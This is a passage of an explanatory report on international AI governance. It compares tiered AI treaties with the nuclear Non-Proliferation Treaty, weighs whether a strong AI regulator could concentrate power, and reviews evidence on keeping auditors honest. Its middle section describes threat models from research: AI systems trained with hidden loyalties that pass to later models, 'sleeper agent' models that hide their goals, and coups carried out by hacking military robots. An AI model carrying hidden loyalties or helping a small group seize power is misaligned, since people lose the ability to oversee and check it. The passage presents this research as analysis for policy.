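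American control over AI chips will weaken unevenly. Smugglers and Chinese chipmakers have the strongest reasons to escape it, while a university or start-up in a friendly country will probably keep buying chips legally. The US government could therefore lose much of its power over the rivals it fears but still be able to cut off customers who pose no threat.

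## What does the nuclear treaty's division of states show about an AI treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 shows that a treaty can entrench the advantage of a few states and still leave most of the others better off. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bans every other member from having them. Almost every country has accepted this division, whereas the United States never needed other countries' consent to control AI chips. An AI treaty that copied the division would probably entrench its leaders more firmly than the NPT did, because a country can use advanced AI to earn money and build better AI.

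### Two kinds of member

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. No other country can qualify, even if it later builds nuclear weapons.

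| Articles | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | May use nuclear energy, and must help to share the technology | The same |
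| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

The treaty is much more precise about inspections than about disarmament. A non-nuclear state must have an inspection agreement in force within 18 months of starting talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. Article VI sets no deadline for the five nuclear states to disarm, and no inspectorate measures their progress.

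The five nuclear-weapon states can also veto amendments, which need the votes of a majority of members, including all five and every member then on the IAEA's governing board. That board has 35 seats, so some non-nuclear states can block an amendment too, but only while they sit on it.

A member may leave the nuclear treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other members and the UN Security Council, where the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed have permanent seats and vetoes.

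### How the bargain was struck

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty. According to a State Department history, they had agreed between themselves to create the main forum for disarmament talks, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. They chaired it together and submitted a joint draft in August 1967. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, US President Johnson (1967) argued that what mattered now was whether nations would agree to "prevent a bad situation from becoming worse", not whether they had nuclear weapons.

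The superpowers' draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, left the article on inspections blank and had no end date. Over the next five months, countries without nuclear weapons won several changes. Mexico proposed a firmer duty to share peaceful nuclear technology and a binding article on disarmament, which became Article VI. Italy objected to the unlimited term, and the final text required members to decide after 25 years how long the treaty should continue.

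The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Most non-nuclear states therefore agreed to their lower status, although their only alternative in 1968 was no treaty. Cuba, Albania, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and the IAEA lists France, India and Brazil among those that abstained. France and China did not join until 1992.

### How the five kept their position

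The 25-year limit gave the other members their best chance to put pressure on the five. In 1995 a majority could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and made the next extension depend on disarmament, and the five had no veto over that choice. Instead, the members extended it indefinitely without a vote, in return for promises of a ban on nuclear tests and of work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. The Middle East zone has not been established either.

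Although the five nuclear-weapon states gained from the treaty's indefinite extension, more than 100 states had sponsored it. American lobbying influenced some of them, but many governments also feared that a temporary treaty would encourage their neighbours to prepare for its expiry.

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 by 2025. Most of the fall followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The cuts did little to weaken the treaty's top tier, because the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each and none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has given up all of its own. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

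The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are renewing their arsenals. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Britain raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, and China's stockpile roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600. Governments can replace old weapons without enlarging their arsenals, but those that buy submarines to last for decades do not expect to disarm soon.

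Courts have been unable to enforce Article VI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not merely hold them, but its advisory opinions are not binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Six of them, including four of the five in the top tier, had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so those cases never began. The Court dismissed the case against Britain on its president's casting vote because it found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued.

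Many non-nuclear states then wrote their own treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Perera (2026) counts 101 supporting states in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty binds only its members.

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the last three conferences ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In May 2026, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks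 on its inspected nuclear sites.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to a single regional dispute. That counts against the idea that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to avoid disarmament. But a failed conference still suits them better than the other members, because it leaves their arsenals and everyone else's duties unchanged. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous", while Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to a Russian news report, РИА Новости's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

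### Countries outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, although Pakistan and Israel voted for it in 1968. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but experts have little doubt that it does.

At first, staying out of the treaty made it harder to buy nuclear technology. After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members later refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. India could then buy nuclear technology and keep its bombs, while other countries had joined the treaty and given up the bomb for similar access. The exemption suggests that a country's treatment depends partly on how useful it is to the treaty's recognized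 nuclear powers.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, after the United States accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The government was ending apartheid and its war in Angola, so it had its own reasons to disarm. The treaty's inspectors helped it prove that it had disarmed.

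### What the other members gained

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, only nine do. Countries without the bomb have gained the most from this, because they are safer if their neighbours do not have it either.

Suppose that two rival neighbours can each build a bomb at a cost of 4. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth 6 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each is 4 worse off. Without inspections, both build, because each does better by building, whatever the other does. It gains a net 2 instead of nothing if its rival abstains, and loses 4 instead of 10 if its rival builds. If inspectors can expose a bomb programme early enough for the rival to match it, a country that starts one can expect to lose 4, so both do better by abstaining. Inspections therefore benefit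 both countries whether or not the United States or Russia ever disarms.

The treaty is only one reason so few countries have the bomb. Early forecasts mostly counted countries that could build one, and many of those never wanted to. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Governments that had already decided against the bomb were also the most willing to sign the treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors missed it until after the 1991 Gulf War.

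The treaty probably made neighbours' promises easier to believe and gave the United States a rule to cite when it pressed other states. If so, it resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which a regulation favours the powerful but still benefits everyone else on balance. Non-nuclear states would then have good reason to demand disarmament but little reason to leave the treaty.

### AI treaties that would create tiers

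In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power and could restrict how a company used its models. Developers that passed inspection could keep the most capable systems.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission made a similar request. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The two leading nuclear powers drafted the nuclear treaty's rules in 1967,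 whereas this call came mainly from countries that are behind in AI. These countries have less reason to protect the leaders' advantage, but they cannot inspect an American or Chinese company unless its government agrees.

An AI agency could not simply copy the IAEA. The NPT requires inspections in countries that have no nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start with the countries that have the most capable models. The IAEA's statute also reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar rule for AI would give the leading countries a lasting say over their own inspections.

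Some campaigners want to stop frontier development altogether. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on superintelligence, and the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a broader demand to halt frontier AI. A ban that covered only new training might not treat every country alike, because it would work like a grandfather clause, letting companies keep the models they already had.

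The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement in 2025 that raises this problem. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing AI. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ operations to train, 100 times the cap. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two thirds each year, a newcomer could match that model within the cap after a little over four years. The draft would also restrict research that could make the cap ineffective. That restriction makes sense for safety, but it could preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. A treaty could avoid this by limiting the use of existing models trained above the cap, if the countries that had them agreed.

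The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made the broadest proposal. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked countries to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for every country to apply them (allAfrica, 2026). Guterres did not say who could keep the most capable systems or who could change the rules. He acknowledged that global institutions still reflect the world of 1945. If the Security Council enforced the framework, the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies.

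Smaller countries at the summit wanted something in return, as non-nuclear states had in 1968. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, a counterpart to the peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wanted countries to be able to shut off their access to a foreign model in an emergency. Shutting off its own access would not stop others from using a dangerous model against Barbados.

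| Proposal | Who could keep the most capable systems | Who could change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Developers that pass inspection | Its governing board, probably including the leading AI countries |
| Cap on new training | Whoever already has models above the cap, unless the treaty limits their use | In the 2025 draft, a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Guterres's framework | Undecided | Undecided |

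The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no binding limits and so creates no tiers. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and to have ways to shut down models they control. The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies as signers. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

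The Paris Call has no power to exclude anyone from frontier AI or to restrain anyone developing it. Guterres had already warned in September that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not be enough, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron later suggested that companies be required to accept the Call's principles before entering a market, allAfrica reports. If governments did this, those with large markets would judge whether companies had complied and so decide which ones could compete there.

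### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage that grows slowly. France has about 290 warheads and can deter Russia, which has thousands, so France does not need to match Russia's arsenal. AI systems, however, can help design their successors. If a treaty let the leading countries continue developing AI and stopped everyone else, the gap could widen every year.

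Non-nuclear states also gave up less than countries would under a tiered AI treaty. Japan can run reactors without building bombs, and inspectors can tell the difference partly because most reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. But the same frontier AI model can find software flaws for an attacker and write software for a bank. Countries that gave up such models would have to buy AI services from the top tier, which would help the leading companies stay ahead. Those companies would then have the money to lobby against any change to the treaty, and a reason to do so.

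Other differences would make it harder to preserve a top tier in AI. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, but a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Better training methods would also let more countries reach the frontier. The leaders would then have a real safety reason to demand stricter inspections of everyone else, which would also protect their own position.

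It is also easier to tell whether a country has exploded a nuclear bomb than whether an AI model is too capable. The NPT could therefore define its top tier by a past event that nobody disputed. In an AI treaty, somebody would have to choose the tests and the passing score, and could set them to suit a particular country or company.

Finally, AI changes too quickly for members to wait 25 years before deciding whether a treaty should continue. ChatGPT is only four years old. A cut-off date set in 2026 would favour whichever companies were ahead that year, and they might have an enormous lead by the time other countries could reconsider.

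## Could a strong AI regulator become the source of concentrated power?

A strong AI regulator could become a source of concentrated power if it controlled the most capable AI systems and could use them to replace the people who would otherwise carry out its orders. The five nuclear-weapon states have kept their privileged position for more than half a century, but their leaders still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. This concern is about AI more capable than today's, so much of the argument relies on hypothetical scenarios.

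### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fear of concentrated power in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. This could begin without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under threat hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority.

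Someone could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they worked normally until that person gave an order. A company executive might tell obedient AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached systems that the army bought. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", which hide their goals until they can act on them. However, according to Forethought, the deception that developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover.

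Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have better hackers and strategists than anyone trying to stop them. Outsiders with weaker AI would also struggle to detect hidden loyalties.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce something they can tax, and all these people can refuse. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that heads of state have relied on generals and senior officials who could overthrow them, and company leaders have relied on boards and executives.

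Suppose a president needs ten commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Replacing five of them with AI systems that always obey raises the chance to 33 per cent, and replacing eight raises it to 64 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real commanders watch each other before deciding, but a president could make full obedience much more likely without replacing every commander.

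Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but machines would have that loyalty only if someone built it into them.

AI could also make rulers less dependent on taxes from their citizens. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue are often less accountable than those that tax their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies.

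Other suppressors lose something when those they police stop cooperating. Wasp workers can kill a policing queen, and players in Lee and colleagues' umpire model can leave the game and take their fees with them. A regulator that got its staff, guards and income from AI would lose much less if people stopped cooperating. Citizens might still vote to abolish it, but they would need someone to enforce the result.

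### How a regulator could reach that position

An agency that only tests models does not have an AI workforce, but it could acquire one through measures that each have a sensible safety purpose.

| Measure | Safety purpose | Effect on the regulator's power |
|---|---|---|
| Merge competing AI projects | Developers stop cutting corners to stay ahead | Nobody else has comparable AI |
| Give only a few officials access to dangerous abilities | Criminals and hostile states cannot use them | Those officials can do things that judges and legislators cannot |
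| Keep research secret | Spies find it harder to steal models | Outsiders cannot see whom the systems obey |
| Decide who may train large models | Nobody can restart the race | The regulator can exclude anyone who might check it |

Merging the projects would make the regulator especially hard to audit. If one project were far ahead, outsiders would not understand its methods well enough to search its AI systems for hidden loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the systems it used might have hidden loyalties too. Several projects of similar ability could supply systems that monitor each other.

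A company might also take control of the regulator. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the US government merges all American AI development in 2029 because it fears China. It puts an Oversight Council of officials and executives in charge. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

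The president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if he succeeds, so he gives up. The models subtly favour Apex, but nobody outside has AI advanced enough to detect this. Apex and the council are fictional, but real regulators also depend on industry for information, and one way companies capture them is through this dependence.

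The United States is still far from this scenario. Officials gained early access to some models in 2026 and delayed their release, but several companies compete at the frontier, and their staff and selected customers use the same models. It would be more worrying if officials relied on a powerful model that nobody outside the government could examine.

### Governments, treaty bodies and firms

A government is the most likely of the three to use AI regulation to seize power, because it already has an army and the legal authority to command it. In another scenario from Forethought, a government centralises AI development for national security, and the president's circle keeps the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature. This could happen only after robots had replaced many soldiers, and when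 Forethought published the scenario, military AI was neither autonomous enough nor common enough.

A treaty body would have to rely on its members for force. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people do, might become a world government in practice if its AI then improved itself fast enough. If a single government ran the project, other countries could restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder for other countries to restrain, but its members could resist any member that became authoritarian. A coalition is therefore safer only if its members can stop each other.

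Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty whose nine founding members are the United States and eight allies. Members would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need the support of five other founders to pass one.

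The draft's list of major decisions does not include changing the 10²⁷ limit. If changing it counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could decide alone who needs permission to compete. The draft's proposer wants every founder to have an off-switch for the project's data centres, but concedes that the United States might refuse.

A firm has no army, and its government can watch it and take it over if it becomes too powerful. But its executives control how it builds its models, so Davidson and his co-authors consider them the people most likely to give those models hidden loyalties. A firm could also become indispensable. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A strong regulator could stop such firms from taking power, but 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of companies may make it easier for officials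 to seize power.

### How AI experts rank the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

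The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm from four of the risks.

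| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation came fourth in average severity, but the top five scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes, at 26.8 per cent.

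These figures are too uncertain to show whether concentrated power is more dangerous than racing. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralisation and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

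The survey's definition of power centralisation also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could have rated the risk highly because of a few very rich companies, without expecting a coup or fearing a regulator.

The experts expected practical measures to reduce both racing and power centralisation, which suggests they did not think that reducing one had to increase the other. But the survey did not specify the measures, so experts may have imagined safety rules when rating racing and antitrust action when rating power centralisation. A government might struggle to do both.

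### One AI project or several

Centralisation is most attractive to people who think a race is likely to end in disaster. A developer without competitors can stop to test a dangerous model without letting someone less careful overtake it. The proposer of Forethought's draft treaty thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI can do AI research, because developers could use the time to put AI to work on safety research. A monopoly could also ban particularly dangerous uses and more easily protect its models from theft.

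The same writer supports an international project only tentatively and has become more hesitant since drafting the plan. One reason is that AI may improve itself less explosively than the plan assumed. Another is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make developers build AI that does what people intend.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans towards keeping several projects, mainly because merging them risks concentrating power, but calls the question very unclear. A merger would end the race between Western companies but not the race with China, which might merge its own projects and try harder to steal American models. If the United States had merged its projects to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically harder to pause. The merged project would have more computing power and might build a lead large enough to slow down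 safely, but bureaucracy could cancel out that advantage.

Competing companies also have reasons to expose each other's faults and to sell good models cheaply, which gives everyone else better tools for resisting those companies. A government could order a merged project to share its models, but a powerful enough project could ignore that order more easily than it could ignore a competitor with equally good AI. Competition offers limited protection, though, because a few companies could collude, and a regulator that licenses developers could shut the competitors down.

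### Whether institutions would slow a seizure of power

Other researchers doubt that anyone could replace so many people so quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think the speed will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, a leader who wanted an army and civil service of machines would need years to buy and install them, and courts, legislators and staff could object during that time.

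In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They see AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relationships between people. A ruler who automated an agency might therefore still depend on people, but different ones, such as the engineers who ran its systems.

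Some evidence suggests that AI cannot yet do all the work that the more extreme scenarios require. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But this could change quickly, because AI already does part of the work of building its successors, as Amodei wrote in September. Even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, an army at war may adopt it quickly, and a few automated battalions might be enough for a coup.

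Kapoor and colleagues want governments to rely less on controlling who has advanced AI and more on making society resilient to its misuse. That would leave less for a powerful regulator to do. Resilience is a weaker answer to the fear of attacks too destructive for any society to absorb.

### Comparing the two dangers

A weak regulator leaves companies and countries racing. A strong one may stop them, but whoever controls it then has far more power to abuse. The table compares the two kinds of regulator using invented probabilities. In each total, the first number is the chance that the race ends in disaster and the second is the chance that a small group permanently seizes power. For simplicity, the table assumes that at most one of these happens.

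| Assumption | Weak regulator | Strong regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The strong regulator stops most racing | 10% + 2% = 12% | 4% + 5% = 9% |
| A foreign competitor keeps racing | 10% + 2% = 12% | 8% + 5% = 13% |
| Nobody can check the strong regulator | 10% + 2% = 12% | 4% + 10% = 14% |
| Courts and competitors can check it | 10% + 2% = 12% | 5% + 3% = 8% |
| Slow adoption makes both dangers small | 3% + 0.2% = 3.2% | 2% + 0.5% = 2.5% |

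A high risk from racing is not enough to justify a strong regulator, because the regulator might reduce that risk only slightly. For example, if the race had a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a regulator would raise the risk of a seizure of power by three percentage points, cutting the risk of disaster to 28 per cent would not outweigh that rise, but cutting it to 24 per cent would. People who disagree about a regulator therefore need to estimate how much it would change each risk, as well as how large the risks are now.

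They also need to decide how bad each outcome would be. If a permanent seizure of power is w times as bad as a disaster caused by racing, the strong regulator is better when

reduction in race risk > w × increase in seizure risk

In the table's first row, the strong regulator lowers the race risk by six points and raises the seizure risk by three, so it is better if w is below 2. Someone who expects a race to end in human extinction might put w below 1, because people would survive a dictatorship, while someone who expects a terrible but recoverable accident could put it well above 2.

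If adoption is slow, the strong regulator reduces the total risk by only 0.7 points, which might not justify delaying useful products. If adoption is fast, the result depends largely on whether China keeps racing and whether anyone can restrain the regulator. A government that sets up a regulator has little control over China, but it can decide how much power the regulator gets and who else can stop it.

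## What has kept enforcers honest?

Enforcers have stayed more honest when the people they examined could not choose or pay them, and when someone else checked their work at random. The best evidence comes from field experiments on pollution auditors in India and road projects in Indonesia. Courts, expiry dates and other institutional checks have sometimes worked too, but each has also failed at times. In 2026, AI companies began letting independent evaluators work inside their offices, on terms the companies largely control.

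### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors could lose clients by reporting too much pollution, and a reputation for leniency attracted new ones. Audits often cost less than taking the required measurements, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

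| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000 |

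Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, because the regulator seldom closed plants that only slightly exceeded the standard.

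The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The timing suggests that pay for accuracy mattered, since auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as that pay began. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's old system had rules against cheating. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. These rules failed because the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator rarely checked the readings.

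### Road builders in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by villagers in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them before construction that government auditors would certainly come.

Engineers later dug samples from the roads to measure the materials, checked local prices and asked villagers about wages. They compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. About 27.7 per cent of the money was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19.2 per cent in audited ones. One version of the analysis gave a smaller estimated effect of about 5 percentage points. Even so, an earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* found that the audits saved more than enough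 to justify their cost.

In other villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, because unpaid workers had a personal reason to complain. They had no effect on missing materials, because everyone could leave the complaining to someone else. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials who distributed the forms could give them to their supporters.

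Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were missing paperwork or broken procedures, which rarely proved theft. Officials also found a way to benefit that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

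The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so an official could lose votes without being prosecuted. Olken estimated that audits reduced the missing share to about 6 per cent where the village head faced an election within two years. This suggests that audits work best when someone can punish the wrongdoing they reveal.

In both experiments, a government had the authority to impose the audit on the people being examined. A national AI regulator or a powerful company might be able to refuse one. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to design a check than about how to force powerful people to accept it.

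### Institutional checks and their failures

One way to check an enforcer is to have a separate body investigate it. Until 1974, Hong Kong left police corruption to a branch of the police. Peter Godber, a senior officer, fled the colony while that branch was investigating him, and the governor then created an anti-corruption commission that answered to him. Its investigators did not depend on the police for promotion, and they broke up groups of officers who shared bribes. But a separate body still needs someone to protect it. In 1977 police officers stormed the commission's offices, and the governor gave an amnesty for most earlier offences.

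Courts can make an enforcer justify its decisions to someone with no stake in them, as they did when they overruled the FCC on telephones. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts, because officials had not adequately explained the decision. Courts do less well when they hear only one side. The secret court that approves US intelligence surveillance turned down just 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials revised or withdrew some weak applications before the court ruled, but nobody was there to argue for the target. A judge reviewing classified AI tests could also hear only one side.

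Publishing rules and reasons lets people outside the courtroom notice abuse too. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools received only 13 per cent of a government grant in the early 1990s, because local officials kept most of the rest. Newspapers then began to publish the amounts sent to each district, and by 2001 the schools' share had risen to more than 80 per cent. However, Uganda made other reforms in the same years, so the newspaper reports may not explain the whole increase. Transparency can also backfire, as it sometimes did in Muthukrishna and colleagues' bribery experiments.

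An expiry date can remove an enforcer that has gone too far. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials, whom the Justice Department might be reluctant to prosecute. The counsels had few limits on their time or money, and by 1999 politicians in both parties thought they had gone too far. Congress got rid of them by letting the law expire. But legislators can also remove the deadline. The Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

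Rotation is meant to stop officials from forming corrupt relationships with the people they oversee. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Klaus Abbink found that pairing bribers with new officials each round reduced bribery. Gujarat's three-year limit did not have this effect, since an auditor who lost one plant still needed to please the next. Limits on moving between an agency and industry address the risk that officials may favour a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in AI, where few people have the necessary expertise, a ban on industry jobs could deter them from working for a regulator.

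Credit-rating agencies before 2008 are the best-known failure of a system in which the party being examined pays the examiner. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to another agency for a better rating. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices could explain some of these downgrades. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

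### Evaluators inside AI companies

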